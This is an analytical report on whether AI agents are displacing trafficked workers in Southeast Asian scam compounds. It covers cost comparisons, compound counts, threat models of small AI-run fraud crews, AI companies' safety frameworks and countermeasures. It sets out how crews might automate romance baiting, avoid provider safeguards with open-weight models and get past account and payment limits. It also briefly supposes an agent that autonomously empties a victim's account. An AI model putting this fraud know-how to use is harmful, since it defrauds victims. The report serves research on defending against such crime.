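First contact comes closest to the top rating among the full jobs. I rated it lower because much of the software that sends the opening messages is not AI, and insiders in 2025 still described people taking over when a target replied.

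The supervision row is the least certain. A model can easily read chats and rank workers, but the models METR tested did badly at the kind of judgment needed to handle unusual cases. If agents replaced most of the operators, a supervisor would spend the day on those cases, as Alibaba's workers did with the chats that the agent could not take. One supervisor might then cover far more conversations than a team leader with 12 operators does now, but would need more skill.

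### Could an agent close?

Insiders argue for keeping people on closing because a small staff handles large sums, and arithmetic partly supports them. If each of the 261 operators in the Myanmar division brings in the $350 a day that USIP assumed, the division takes about $2.7 million in a 30-day month. If ten closers each earn $3,000 a month, replacing them saves $30,000, or 1.1% of the takings, so an agent that collected 2% less would lose the boss money. Replacing the operators, at the highest recorded base wage of $700, saves about $183,000, not counting food and guards. Agents could bring in nearly 7% less than the operators and the boss would still break even.

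Closers may receive a share of the proceeds, as managers do, which would change the calculation. If they received 10%, they would cost the division $274,000 a month, more than all the operators' base wages, and a boss would have a strong motive to try software. I know of no reliable figure for a closer's share, though it matters more to this question than most of the benchmarks do.

An agent would have a clear advantage over a human closer because it could consult the whole chat before every reply. At 40 messages a day, a two-month friendship runs to 2,400 messages. A closer who spent five seconds on each would need more than three hours to catch up, and presumably skims or relies on the operator's notes. An agent could remember, for example, that the victim's brother once lost money in a pyramid scheme. If the same agent had built the friendship, there would be no handover and so no change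 of style for the victim to notice. An agent also could not disappear with a victim's last deposit, as a dishonest closer might.

Javo's persuasiveness is harder to judge. In tests with simulated customers, Tannenbaum scored it at 7.01 out of 10, slightly above people with at least five years in sales (6.88) and well above the best general-purpose model (6.21). A version without Javo's training in honest conduct, such as making no claim that is absent from the catalogue, scored 7.13. That difference is within the margin of error, so a fraudster would gain little by removing the training. But simulated customers have no savings to lose. A real victim at this stage may telephone the bank, bring in a daughter or insist on another video call, and the closer then also has to do voice and video work, where agents are weakest.

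Date Bait also provides some evidence of what bosses prefer. It demanded roughly $1,200 from its victims and let software do part of the trust building, but still had a person using ChatGPT press for the money. The bosses may have kept a person in that job out of habit, or because they needed someone who knew which account was open that day. The sum was too small for fear of a large loss to explain the choice.

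I think a specially trained agent could now close many ordinary victims by text, but would do worse than a good closer with the few who are rich, suspicious and want to talk rather than text. A boss could test this first on people the closers had already given up on, since a clumsy message to them would lose nothing.

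## Whether AI is replacing compound workers so far

By late 2026, AI agents could probably do most of an operator's work, but that doesn't show that syndicates have used them to do it. The usual estimate of the workforce still relies on 2023 figures, so it wouldn't reflect any fall in jobs since then. Indirect evidence has to come from costs, counts of compounds and the jobs that syndicates still advertise.

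### Replacement, expansion or dispersal

The compounds could change through replacement, expansion or dispersal. In replacement, a company uses AI to take the same amount of money from victims with fewer workers. In expansion, it keeps its workers and uses AI to reach more victims. In dispersal, the large sites break up into small crews in ordinary buildings or other countries, with or without help from AI.

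| What to look at | Replacement | Expansion | Dispersal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Fewer | About as many | As many or fewer, in small groups |
| Money taken | About the same | More | Could go either way |
| Buildings | Dormitories empty even where police leave them alone | Compounds stay full or grow | Large sites close while crews rent hotels and flats |
| Job adverts | First-contact jobs dry up | Every job continues | The same jobs in new places |

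A rise in takings per worker doesn't show whether AI is replacing workers or helping companies expand. Suppose a company has 200 operators who each bring in $350 a day, the amount USIP assumed, for a total of $70,000. If AI doubles what each operator can do, the company could keep 100 operators and still take $70,000 a day, or keep all 200 and take $140,000. Each operator would bring in $700 a day either way.

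The changes can also happen together. A crew of 15 that leaves a compound might use an agent for first contact and reach more people than before.

### What 100 chats a day cost

Koorimannil, the worker who smuggled records out of Tai Chang, chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. The table shows the estimated monthly cost to a company of 100 chats a day, handled either by an operator like him or by an AI agent.

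Most of the sourced figures for the operator come from Amerhauser and Thill. Their pay and resale ranges are wide, so the table uses $500 a month for pay and $5,000 to buy a trafficked worker. They also cite a Vietnamese survivor who alleged that a manager in O'Smach, Cambodia, paid the local police $30,000 a month. The best current price for the agent is $0.06 per chat, from Tannenbaum's 2026 sales trial.

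| Cost per month | Operator | Agent | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $500 | – | Sourced range (Amerhauser and Thill) |
| Purchase of the worker | $417 | – | Sourced price range; spread over an assumed 12 months |
| Food and bed | $150 | – | Assumed |
| Guards and team leader | $150 | – | Assumed |
| Bribes | $60 | – | Sourced bribe; shared among an assumed 500 workers |
| Office, computer, internet | $75 | – | Assumed |
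| Model use | – | $180 | Sourced price per chat (Tannenbaum); one such chat per target per day assumed |
| Extra accounts | – | $100 | Assumed |
| Engineering | – | $100 | Assumed: one engineer on $5,000 for 50 agents |
| Recovering from bans | – | $100 | Assumed |
| A person for calls and odd cases | – | $135 | Assumed: a tenth of an operator |
| Total | $1,352 | $615 | |

On these figures, the agent costs less than half as much as the operator. But more than half of the agent's total cost is assumed, and the comparison changes with the kind of worker the company has.

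A company that has already recovered a captive's purchase price and pays him nothing spends only $435 a month on him, which is less than the agent costs. A small crew that hires willing people has no guards or purchase price to cover, but it has to pay wages. At $700 a month, the top of the range for compound wages, plus food, a bed and equipment, each worker would cost $925 a month, more than the agent. The workers whom syndicates treat worst may therefore be the last they can save money by replacing.

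The agent's cost also depends on how many messages it exchanges with each target. Tannenbaum's chats had a median of eight messages, close to the five exchanges a day that Koorimannil could have managed with each target. A closer friendship might involve 40 messages a day. Model use would then cost five times as much, $900 a month, and the agent's total would be $1,335, almost the same as the operator's. However, the agent could keep up that pace with 100 people, while an operator could not, because it would mean a reply every 29 seconds for 16 hours.

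The size of the bribe is uncertain, but it makes little difference. In Shwe Kokko, Myanmar, an armed group charged every worker a "tax" of $248 in 2024, according to Amerhauser and Thill. If the group collected it once a year, that is about $21 per worker a month. They also report an allegation that the group paid between $19 million and $96 million a year to people in the military-controlled government. Total bribes may be much higher than the table allows for, but nobody knows how many workers' takings paid for them.

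Raids could matter far more than any of these costs. If a raid stops an operator who brings in $350 a day from working for a month, the company loses $10,500. One such raid a year would add an average of $875 to the operator's monthly cost. An AI agent would avoid that cost, although the table includes a cost for bans instead.

Replacing the operator with an agent saves a company $737 a month, which is small beside what the operator brings in. Keeping the operator and adding an agent could be much more profitable. If 100 extra chats a day brought in even a quarter of what an operator's chats do, the company would take in about $2,600 a month, and the agent would cost $615. As long as there are new targets to contact and closers to handle them, a boss has more reason to expand than to replace anyone.

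### Was forced labour cheaper than AI?

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues in late 2024 and 2025 that trafficked workers cost less than access to commercial models. Model prices have since fallen sharply. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. They found that OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question in January 2025, and that less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

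If the price of a sales chat fell at the same rate, a chat that cost $0.06 in mid-2026 would have cost $0.78 a year earlier. A hundred chats a day would then have cost $2,340 a month, well above the $1,352 for an operator, so the insiders would have been right.

That calculation depends heavily on how fast AI costs fall. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measured the rate on five benchmarks of maths, science and games of skill, none of which resembles friendly chat. Roodman and Bye estimate that the fall slows to 4.7-fold a year once a performance level is two years old. AI's ability to make small talk is not new, so the slower rate may suit it better. At that rate, the agent would have cost $1,281 a month in mid-2025, just less than the operator. *The Price of Progress* (2025) quotes other researchers' estimates of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold a year for two maths tests. The lower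 rate would put the agent at about $1,000 a month.

A price from 2025 is a better test than any of these extrapolations. In July and August 2025, the decoy accounts that Spokoyny and colleagues ran on open-weight models cost about $2 on the busiest day. If only 20 conversations were active that day, each cost 10 cents, and 100 would have cost $10 a day, or $300 a month. So model use was already cheaper than an operator's pay when some of the insiders spoke.

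So the insiders were probably wrong about the price of the models themselves, at least by the middle of 2025. They may have been thinking of the most expensive commercial models, or of the other costs of automation, such as engineers and new accounts. Unpaid captives were cheaper than full automation, and may still be. One reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article argued that the price of finished work falls much more slowly than the price of the model, because someone still has to check the output and deal with failures.

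Further price cuts will therefore change the comparison less than one might expect from the 13-fold figure. Even if model use were free, the agent in the table would still cost $435 a month. Fewer bans, or an agent that needed less help from people, would now make more difference.

### Counting compounds

Cambodia has the most counts of scam compounds, and they appear to contradict each other. Amnesty International's *Falling Through the Cracks* (2026) lists 86 confirmed compounds at the end of April 2026, against 53 in its report of June 2025. Amnesty reached 86 by adding 33 newly identified sites to its old list, so a site that opened in 2021 and came to its attention in 2025 would raise the total just as a new one would. The Straits Times described the change as 86 compounds in operation, up from 53 a year earlier, which makes it sound like rapid growth.

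The list also includes places that may have closed. Amnesty found evidence that the authorities had intervened at 24 of the 86 sites during the crackdown that began in July 2025, and documented mass escapes or releases at seven more where nobody reported police. If all 31 had shut, 55 would remain, but the number could be higher because at least three of the 24 still held people after the police came. The count is good evidence that the crackdown missed many compounds, but it can't show whether the number of workers rose or fell.

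The government's figures are much larger. Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Clears 624 Online Scam Sites, Says No Scam Compounds Remain* (2026) reports that by 20 August the authorities had raided 624 sites, collected evidence at another 169 that scammers had abandoned, and detained nearly 30,000 suspects. That is about 48 people per raid. Large compounds hold hundreds or thousands of people, so most of the raided sites must have been small, or most of their workers had already left.

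Amnesty's research ends in April, so it doesn't directly contradict the government's claim in August that no compounds remained. Amnesty also counts only places where it found people losing their liberty or suffering other abuses, while the government's raids covered any suspected scam location. Chhay Sinarith, the minister in charge, called Amnesty's findings "selective, one-sided", according to Reuters' *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026).

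Independent observers doubt the August claim, but not all dismiss it. In ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026), the trafficking consultant Mark Taylor says there are credible signs that significant operations continue and still recruit foreign workers. Michael Brosowski of Blue Dragon, an anti-trafficking group in Vietnam, says some compounds have certainly closed and that calls from trafficked people have fallen drastically. The drop in calls is the clearest sign that fewer people are held in Cambodia, although calls to one group may not represent workers from Africa or South Asia.

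The minister himself said that some groups had dispersed into guesthouses, condominiums, rented houses, vehicles and coffee shops. Operators can't hold workers captive behind a fence in a coffee shop, so at least some of the industry must now rely on people who stay by choice or under threats that work at a distance.

Scam companies in Myanmar have kept building compounds. Soldiers raided KK Park, one of the best-known compounds on the Thai border, in October 2025 and then demolished part of it. *Myanmar Declares a 'Zero Tolerance' Policy for Cyberscams* (Kinetz, 2025) reports that about 1,500 of KK Park's workers, out of an estimated tens of thousands, left through official channels in Thailand. More than 90% therefore went elsewhere. One company moved dozens of staff and their computers to a nearby compound to restart a gold investment scam as fast as possible. More than 200 African workers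 turned up at another site.

Syndicates have built at least 25 new compounds deep inside Myanmar since that crackdown, according to satellite imagery described in DVB's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people*. Devices at 13 of them went online through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, between early March and the end of May 2026, so at least those 13 were in use.

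The construction of new dormitories is the strongest evidence against replacement, since a syndicate that expected to do without operators within a year or two would have little reason to build housing for them. But the new sites may only house people who used to work at places like KK Park, in which case they show only that syndicates still want those workers, not that they want more. Satellite images also don't show how many people are indoors, and a syndicate may build for gambling or to rent out the space.

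### Who companies still want to hire

Job adverts are more direct evidence of what companies can't yet automate. Le reports that in late October 2026, a recruiter on a Telegram channel for jobs in Cambodia offered $4,000 to $5,000 a month for a model in Pakistan, working from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m. The same recruiter wanted a "real model" in Vietnam for "European love stories" and another for Malaysia. The Cambodian security analyst Moses Ngeth told Le that such adverts usually seek attractive women to appear on video calls in romance scams.

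That pay is six or seven times the highest base wage that Amerhauser and Thill recorded for compound workers. If companies pay it, they value a live face on a call far more than typed conversation, which agrees with the evidence that AI is still weak at live video. However, the salary is only advertised, and recruiters also use large salaries as bait. The Korea Times' *‘Earn $8,900 a month’* (2025) describes adverts that promise that sum, free flights and luxury housing to lure young Koreans into phone fraud abroad.

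Companies also still advertise for the work that agents do most easily. After the raid on KK Park, one offered to bring people from Myanmar to Phnom Penh, with or without passports, if they could do "finding and chatting" with cryptocurrency clients (Kinetz). Cyber Scam Monitor's *Site BM28* (2026) describes an undated Khmer advert for "Add Contact" work, which usually means finding targets and starting conversations with them, at a property in Poipet, Cambodia.

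These adverts show that first-contact jobs existed, but not how many there were. A company may hire two people to check what software sends and still call the job "Add Contact". Ngeth has read 4,991 scam job adverts posted between 2023 and 2026, and sorting them by job and month could make them much more useful. If AI is replacing operators, their share of the adverts should fall while companies keep advertising for models, managers and engineers.

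Experienced workers are advertising too. Analysts at Humanity Research Consultancy, a British group, told Le that more people now post CVs listing the languages they speak, the countries they have targeted and the size of the teams they have managed. This could mean that skilled workers are in demand or that many have lost their jobs, and the CVs don't show whether any job losses came from raids or automation.

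Vietnamese police estimated that the 89 people they charged over the hotel-based scams had stolen 50 billion dong, nearly $2 million, since June 2026. Over four months, that is about $180 per person a day, roughly half of what USIP assumed for a compound operator. The true amount per operator may be higher, because police rarely find all the money and the 89 may include people who never spoke to victims. Still, the figure gives no sign that this crew used AI to bring in more money with fewer people.

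### What Interpol and Ling Li expect

Neal Jetton, who leads Interpol's cybercrime directorate, told Bloomberg in February 2026 that AI had not yet reduced the number of people trafficked into South-East Asia. He expected that it would, and predicted fewer "worker bees" over time. In the article, which The Star carried, he asked why a syndicate would bring people to one country, traffic them to another and bribe officials on the way when it could bring fewer people and use AI.

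His reasoning matches the cost table, where buying workers, guarding them and paying bribes make up nearly half of an operator's costs. It doesn't fit a company that already holds its captives, because that company has paid to bring them there. His forecast is more likely to come true because companies recruit fewer people than because they release the workers they have. That would be hard to notice, because companies would not hire or traffic anyone new when workers leave or escape.

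Ling Li, co-author of *Scam: Inside Southeast Asia's Cybercrime Compounds*, expects a similar change. In *AI may replace people in Southeast Asia's scam complexes* (Ang, 2025), Li says that AI already writes and sends the opening messages in some centres and may eventually take over the later stages. Governments have pressed Cambodia and Myanmar to act largely because their own citizens were trapped there. Li worries that they may lose interest when fewer are, and that police would find it harder to recruit informants.

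Stephanie Baroud of Interpol is less sure that trafficking will fall. She told Ang that criminal networks would use their trafficking routes for other purposes, so AI would "simply reshape" the problem. Jetton could still be right about operators, because a syndicate can want fewer of them while continuing to traffic people for ransom or resale.

All three spoke before the summer of 2026, when Cambodia reported most of its results and Blue Dragon reported its drop in calls. Jetton's view that trafficking had not fallen may now be out of date for Cambodia. But the drop came in the country with the largest crackdown, so it only weakly supports his explanation.

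### Why raids and AI look alike

Police raids and AI agents can both empty a dormitory, shrink a company and lead its boss to rely on a few willing, experienced people, so these changes alone don't show that AI is replacing workers. Cambodia's crackdown started in July 2025 and Myanmar's in October, in the same period that cheap models became good enough to hold a conversation.

Raids and software also affect each other. Raids make captives more expensive by adding risk, moving costs and higher bribes, which gives bosses a reason to try software. Software makes a small crew more productive, and a small crew can more easily abandon a compound before the police arrive. It would then be wrong to credit either cause with the whole change.

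Amnesty's account of mass releases shows how hard it is to separate their causes. Between December 2025 and April 2026, people left 16 compounds in large groups. In early 2026, managers at one site told a young East African woman, whom Amnesty calls Winta, that police were on their way, and drove her and others across the country to a second compound. She spent ten days in a dark room, where she was beaten, before they left her on the edge of Poipet. The managers evidently still valued the workers when they moved them, but no longer valued Winta when they abandoned her. Perhaps the second site was also expecting police. A company that had replaced its operators with AI might have released people in the same way, and Amnesty says only that the crackdown probably played a role.

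Police counts also depend on police effort. Sri Lanka reported more than 1,000 arrests of foreigners for suspected cybercrime in the first months of 2026, and Le lists crews as far away as Croatia, Nigeria and Madagascar. Lucente calls the pattern displacement rather than disruption. But arrests in new countries could rise because crews have dispersed or because police have started looking. According to Baroud, some of the new centres belong to local gangs who copied the method, so crews that fled Cambodia can't account for all of them.

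Comparing places with and without raids would help separate the effect of AI from that of raids. Suppose adverts for first-contact work fell by 40% over a year in Cambodia and by 10% in a country without raids. AI could explain the 10%, since it is available in both countries, and raids would be the likelier cause of the other 30 points. The comparison would understate AI's effect if crews fled Cambodia for the other country and hired there. Myanmar's new inland compounds might be a suitable comparison, if their staff could be counted.

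The prices at which compounds resell workers are another possible test of whether AI is replacing them. Amerhauser and Thill found that the price of a worker varies with the pressure on companies to close and with labour shortages. A raid can lower prices, because fleeing companies sell workers cheaply, or raise them, because the remaining companies then run short of staff. If agents were replacing operators, prices should fall even in months and places without raids. The evidence would have to come from brokers' messages, which police sometimes seize.

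The most useful data are probably on the scammers' own phones and computers. Seized devices can show how many conversations each worker held, and whether a person typed or approved each message before it was sent. A crew's records from before and after it left a compound would show whether it lost workers because of the move or because software had taken over their chats. Cambodian police have seized many such devices, but Lucente notes that police forces do not collect their data in a form that captures AI use.

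## What the evidence changes in threat models of AI fraud

A threat model describes who could cause a harm, by what steps, what limits them and where someone could stop them. The evidence from the compounds supports two threat models for AI fraud. In the first, which investigators have documented in detail, a compound's workers use AI to chat with victims. In the second, a small crew with no compound runs AI agents that chat with victims on their own. The second model is partly a projection, because although Vietnamese police have arrested small crews and OpenAI found a partly automated network in the Date Bait case, nobody has yet described a crew whose agents carried on romance baiting for weeks without supervision.

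| | Compound with AI-assisted workers | Small crew running agents |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A syndicate with hundreds of staff, guards and protection from officials | Perhaps 5 to 15 willing people who rent most of what they need |
| Steps | Recruit and hold operators; send openings by software; chat with AI drafts; hand victims to a closer; launder | Set up agents; obtain accounts; let agents chat and pass odd cases to a person; close; launder |
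| Limiting resource | Operators, and the means to keep them | Accounts, phone numbers, payment routes and closers |
| Scale | About 26,000 conversations a day in a division with 261 operators | As many conversations if it can pay for them, but fewer closings |
| Where someone could stop it | Recruitment, borders, the building, its internet connection, model providers, platforms, banks and exchanges | Platforms, phone companies, banks and exchanges; model providers only if the crew uses a commercial model |

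The figure for the compound's scale assumes that every operator in the Myanmar division keeps up 100 conversations a day, as Koorimannil did. At the earlier estimate of $615 a month per 100 chats, a crew would pay about $160,000 a month to run as many conversations. That is far more than a crew starting with $4,000 could afford, so it would have to grow before reaching that scale.

The crew would not need to spend much on software. One survivor told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of a fake investment site, with its source code, cost a little over $200. In *Automation, Artificial Intelligence, and the Evolving Cybercrime Landscape in Southeast Asia*, Ojha (2026) expects ready-made AI tools to let people with little technical skill enter the trade. Ojha, who works on cybercrime for UNODC, gives no cases, but the price of that site supports this expectation.

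### Where the limits move

A syndicate that relies on people to chat with victims grows by finding more operators. If AI agents can do the chatting at low cost, the syndicate can grow until it runs short of something else, most likely social media accounts, phone numbers, payment routes or closers it can trust.

Accounts may already cost more than the model that runs the conversations. Gressel and colleagues report that scammers often set up profiles with identities that cost $70 to $100 each. Suppose an account can carry 20 conversations and lasts a month before the platform removes it. A hundred conversations would then need five accounts, which would cost $350 to $500 if each needs its own identity, compared with $180 for the model. The accounts could cost less, since one identity may serve for several profiles.

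Suppliers evidently saw a market for tools that help scammers get and keep accounts before AI agents could chat. Of the 13 products in the 007TG suite that C4ADS describes, at least eight supplied phone numbers or payment cards, disguised the user's connection, or helped accounts survive bans. The scam networks OpenAI has described also needed an account or a number on another company's service to reach their targets.

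A scam operation needs more payment routes as it takes in more money. The New York laundering network allegedly moved about $307,000 through each of its bank accounts, so the Myanmar division's estimated $2.7 million a month would use up about nine such accounts every month. The personal accounts that Zhao Dong's group borrowed each carried about $4,500 a month, so moving the same sum would take about 600 of them. Doubling the revenue would roughly double the accounts and commission needed, however cheap AI models become.

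The number of closers also limits how much a crew can earn. Suppose 1% of conversations are in the Sinker at any time and each closer can handle 20 victims. The division's 26,000 conversations would then need 13 closers. A crew with two closers could handle only the 40 victims that 4,000 conversations would produce, so holding more conversations would earn it nothing extra. AI agents could lift this limit before the others, since current agents can probably close many ordinary victims by text.

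### What would refute this

Prices are the clearest test of whether accounts and mules are scarce. If they cost no more after agents spread through the industry, they were not scarce. Ojha reports that criminals already use bots to create and maintain mule accounts, but the bulletin gives no figure for how many of these accounts survive a bank's checks. If bots did this reliably at scale, a crew could use them to overcome two of the four limits.

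Seized records could also refute the argument, for example by showing that a crew's AI agents took large sums from victims without a human closer. A crew that had plenty of accounts and launderers but still hired people to chat could refute it too, because conversation would still limit its fraud.

The argument could also fail if scammers run short of victims first. Koorimannil's records showed 50,000 targets in a month. If only a tenth of the usual estimate of 300,000 workers matched that rate, they would target 1.5 billion people a month. Many people must already receive several such messages, and may answer fewer as the number rises. Agents would then mostly take victims from other scammers, and total losses would grow much less than the number of conversations.

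### What police lose without a building

Scam compounds are hard to hide. Satellite images show their construction, and connection data from devices inside shows which internet companies serve them. The Associated Press analysed more than 200,000 device connections supplied by International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking group. American-registered companies carried one in five signals at four Myanmar compounds linked to sanctioned entities. The analysis worked because investigators already knew where the compounds were, whereas a crew in a rented flat produces internet traffic that looks much like the neighbours'.

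If agents replaced scam workers, investigators would also lose witnesses. The Associated Press and C4ADS learned which software to examine by interviewing scammers who had used it, and OpenAI banned three accounts because of information the AP passed on. Without those workers, evidence about the conversations would lie mainly with AI companies, platforms and the crews, so researchers would depend much more on what companies choose to publish.

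Armed groups and officials have kept many visible compounds open. A crew in an ordinary hotel has less protection, and police in most countries can raid it if they find it. An arrested crew member may also know the whole operation, while a compound's operators know little beyond their own floor. Police would probably find a smaller share of crews than of compounds but learn more from each one.

Foreign governments may lose interest too, as Ling Li warned. Ang describes pressure on the region rising after cases such as the kidnapping of the Chinese actor Wang Xing in Thailand and the murder of a South Korean tourist near a Cambodian compound. Fraud losses give some governments another reason to act, and the United States now has a Scam Center Strike Force. That reason is weaker for countries whose citizens are more often held captive than defrauded. Their embassies have been among those asking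 for people to be freed, and they would have less cause to press for arrests if the compounds held fewer captives.

### Fewer captives, and the people already held

On the other hand, automation would spare many people from captivity. Suppose the 261 operators in the Myanmar division were all captives who stayed for 18 months, the length of one survivor's contract. The division would need 174 new people a year to replace them. If agents took over as people left, recruiters would have no reason to deceive those 174. Sparing them would outweigh any loss of satellite evidence, unless the crews that replaced the compounds did far more harm to the people they defrauded.

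People already inside the compounds would not automatically benefit. When one insider told a team leader that they could not go on scamming, the leader replied that the company had spent a lot to bring them to Cambodia and wanted the money back. A company that stopped needing operators could still demand that money. Another worker's family paid $40,000 to get them out of Myanmar. An operator who takes in $350 a day would bring in that much in 114 days, but it would take 400 days if competition from agents cut the daily takings to $100. So ransom becomes more attractive to the company as a captive's work loses value.

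Companies could also keep unpaid captives working, sell them, or abandon them as managers abandoned Winta. A fall in recruitment would therefore be a poor measure of how the remaining captives are faring.

Gressel and colleagues recommend legal immunity for people whom syndicates forced into crime, help with reintegration, and investigations that reach beyond low-level recruiters. Automation makes the first two more urgent, because a company that no longer needs its workers may release hundreds at once. Workers who face arrest have a reason to avoid the police, who would then lose perhaps the last large group of witnesses to how the compounds worked.

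### How AI companies' safety frameworks treat fraud

AI companies handle misuse through usage policies and safety frameworks. Usage policies forbid certain uses, including fraud, and companies ban customers they catch breaking them. Safety frameworks set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for before it releases a model, and what it must do if it finds them. Most of these frameworks concentrate on catastrophes such as biological weapons rather than fraud.

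Meta's framework is an exception. The current version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, lists large losses from "scaled long form fraud, extortion, and scams" among its catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and names pig butchering as an example. If a model could substantially contribute to such an outcome, Meta promises not to deploy it until safeguards have reduced the risk.

Meta's description of the threat has changed in a way that fits the compound evidence. Meta (2025) described automating a scam from end to end, and listed long-term planning and the use of web tools as enabling capabilities. The current version covers automating targeting, messaging, grooming "and/or" the movement of funds, so a model that took over only part of the fraud could count. Its examples of enabling capabilities are running tens of thousands of realistic accounts and laundering money with little human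 help. Accounts and laundering are two of the limits that a crew with cheap agents would face.

The framework is harder to apply to fraud. Meta considers only outcomes that people could not already achieve at that scale or cost without general-purpose AI, and whose harm is immediate or impossible to remedy. Compounds stole billions before they had chatbots. Romance baiting takes weeks, and investigators sometimes recover part of the money. Meta leaves harms that are gradual or can be partly remedied to its other safety processes, so its staff could reasonably disagree about whether a given fraud qualifies.

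Meta's tests for fraud are also vaguer than its tests for hacking. A model that solves at least 75% of the simple challenges in any category of hacking, with ten tries at each, goes on to harder tests, but Meta has published no such threshold for fraud. It says that experts will identify scammers' largest bottlenecks, then design evaluations and thresholds for the capabilities that might remove them. That order is sensible, and the compound evidence suggests starting with accounts and payments. Meta would learn little from testing friendly conversation, because many models would pass.

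OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not fraud. That version also removed persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Critics objected to the removal. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a social and regulatory matter instead of a core risk.

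In May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new laws in California and the EU, while keeping its Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). The new document covers risks of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Its four categories are cyber offence, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The manipulation category mainly concerns influence operations and elections, and OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory.

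Fraud can do enormous damage without any single incident causing $1 billion in losses. At $100,000 a victim, a syndicate would have to defraud 10,000 people to reach that total, and each case would normally count as a separate crime. The US Federal Trade Commission estimates that fraud cost Americans nearly $200 billion in 2024, according to the Associated Press. That is almost 200 times the $1 billion threshold, although it covers every kind of fraud and much of it presumably involved no AI. A company could account for such losses by adding them up across one campaign, or across one kind of misuse over a year.

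The loss-of-control category oddly includes autonomous conduct by a model that would be theft if a person did it. An agent that emptied a pensioner's account would seem to fall within the category if it acted on its own initiative, but would probably count as ordinary misuse if it acted on a syndicate's instructions.

OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often works better for manipulation than testing beforehand. The same is probably true of fraud, because a friendly message is criminal only when someone uses it to defraud. But a company can monitor only the models it hosts. For an open-weight model, the release decision is the developer's last chance to limit misuse, so Meta's fraud category can help there in a way that bans cannot.

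These texts may change soon. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model neared a critical threshold for hacking. Because hacking prompted the revision, OpenAI may not change how it treats fraud. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) likewise describes an emerging industry consensus on domains such as weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyber threats.

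### Which countermeasures survive the change

**Detection over whole conversations.** Existing filters judge one message at a time and miss romance baiting. Gressel and colleagues propose looking for patterns over weeks, such as rapid intimacy followed by a turn to money. This would work against human operators as well as AI agents, because both follow the same playbook. However, neither platforms nor model providers can count on seeing the whole conversation. Software on the victim's own phone could read everything without sending it anywhere, which would address much of the privacy concern.

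Detectors would still raise false alarms. Suppose one in 1,000 long online friendships is a scam, and a detector catches 90% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of genuine friendships. Only about 8% of its alerts would identify actual scams. Ang quotes the crime researcher Jacob Sims saying that platforms avoid aggressive measures because they might shut out legitimate users. A mistaken private warning would do much less harm than a wrongly blocked account, so even an imprecise detector might be useful on a phone.

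**Identity checks for model access.** C4ADS recommends that AI developers verify customers before letting their software connect to a model. The two software suites it examined, KT and 007TG, suggest that such checks might catch some vendors and miss others. KT's advertising named a Singaporean company that does not appear in the official register, so a check could have exposed it. C4ADS concludes that 007TG was probably run by HiSeven, which would presumably have passed because it had a registered company in Singapore and had signed a memorandum of understanding with Alibaba Cloud in 2024.

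Checks on software developers would miss an operator who pastes messages into an ordinary ChatGPT account, and a crew that runs an open-weight model has no provider to check it. The checks would still make it harder for crews to use the best commercial models. C4ADS suggests that translation companies monitor the volume and origin of requests. This could catch a compound, but it could also flag honest exporters and migrant communities, who translate a lot of messages too.

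The law does little to stop companies that sell software to scammers. According to C4ADS, the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems but does not explicitly prohibit the tools scammers use, and American and British prosecutors generally pursue the fraud itself. C4ADS wants police to have formal criteria for deciding when a software company knowingly supports scams.

Requiring models to always admit to being AI would hinder a crew that uses AI agents but not a compound's human operators, and open-weight models would escape the requirement. Gressel and colleagues also suggest that people test a suspicious partner with counting or spatial puzzles that humans do better. These tests become less reliable as models improve, and a crew can hand the chat to a person when a test comes up. They also help only victims who are already suspicious.

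Duties on banks and platforms have the strongest case, because they affect accounts and payments whether a person or an AI agent writes the messages. Agents also still have the most trouble with trust and identity in laundering and account creation. The Associated Press reports that the UK, the EU, Australia and Singapore now require companies to do more against scams or face penalties, while the United States relies on voluntary cooperation. Sascha Meinrath of Penn State University told the agency that American companies have no reason to spend money on prevention while "the cost of facilitating scamming is zero".

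Countries' rules differ in how far they cover romance baiting. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse many victims of domestic transfer fraud, up to £85,000 a claim. But a victim who buys cryptocurrency in their own name and sends it to the scammer is generally not covered. Singapore's loss-sharing rules cover certain phishing scams in which the victim did not authorise the payment, so they exclude most romance baiting. Australia's law is broader and places duties on banks, phone companies and digital platforms.

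Payment checks will bring fees and delays for bank customers, and banks will block some honest payments. Privacy limits what other companies can do. The internet providers that carried the compounds' traffic told the Associated Press that they cannot see its content. Without reading anyone's messages, a bank can see that a customer has sent their savings to a company that opened its account last week. Payment checks are therefore easier to defend than general surveillance of private chats, even though they come late in the fraud.

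### Call centres and business email

The compound evidence applies only partly to telephone fraud. Call-centre scams also use scripts, shifts and junior staff, and some compounds run them. But callers must speak live, and agents remain much weaker at live speech than at text. However, a caller posing as a tax official may need only one conversation, so an agent would not have to remember two months of invented personal details. Filters can also recognise threats more easily than affection, so model providers' safeguards should work better here than against romance baiting, although a crew could still avoid them by using open-weight models.

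In business email fraud, someone poses as a supplier or manager and persuades an employee to pay an invoice into the wrong account. This may take only a few messages, so a gang doesn't need a hall full of operators and has few chat jobs for AI to replace. An agent could still help the gang research more companies and write more convincing requests. Some of these frauds begin with hacking a company's mailbox, a task on which the compounds offer no evidence.

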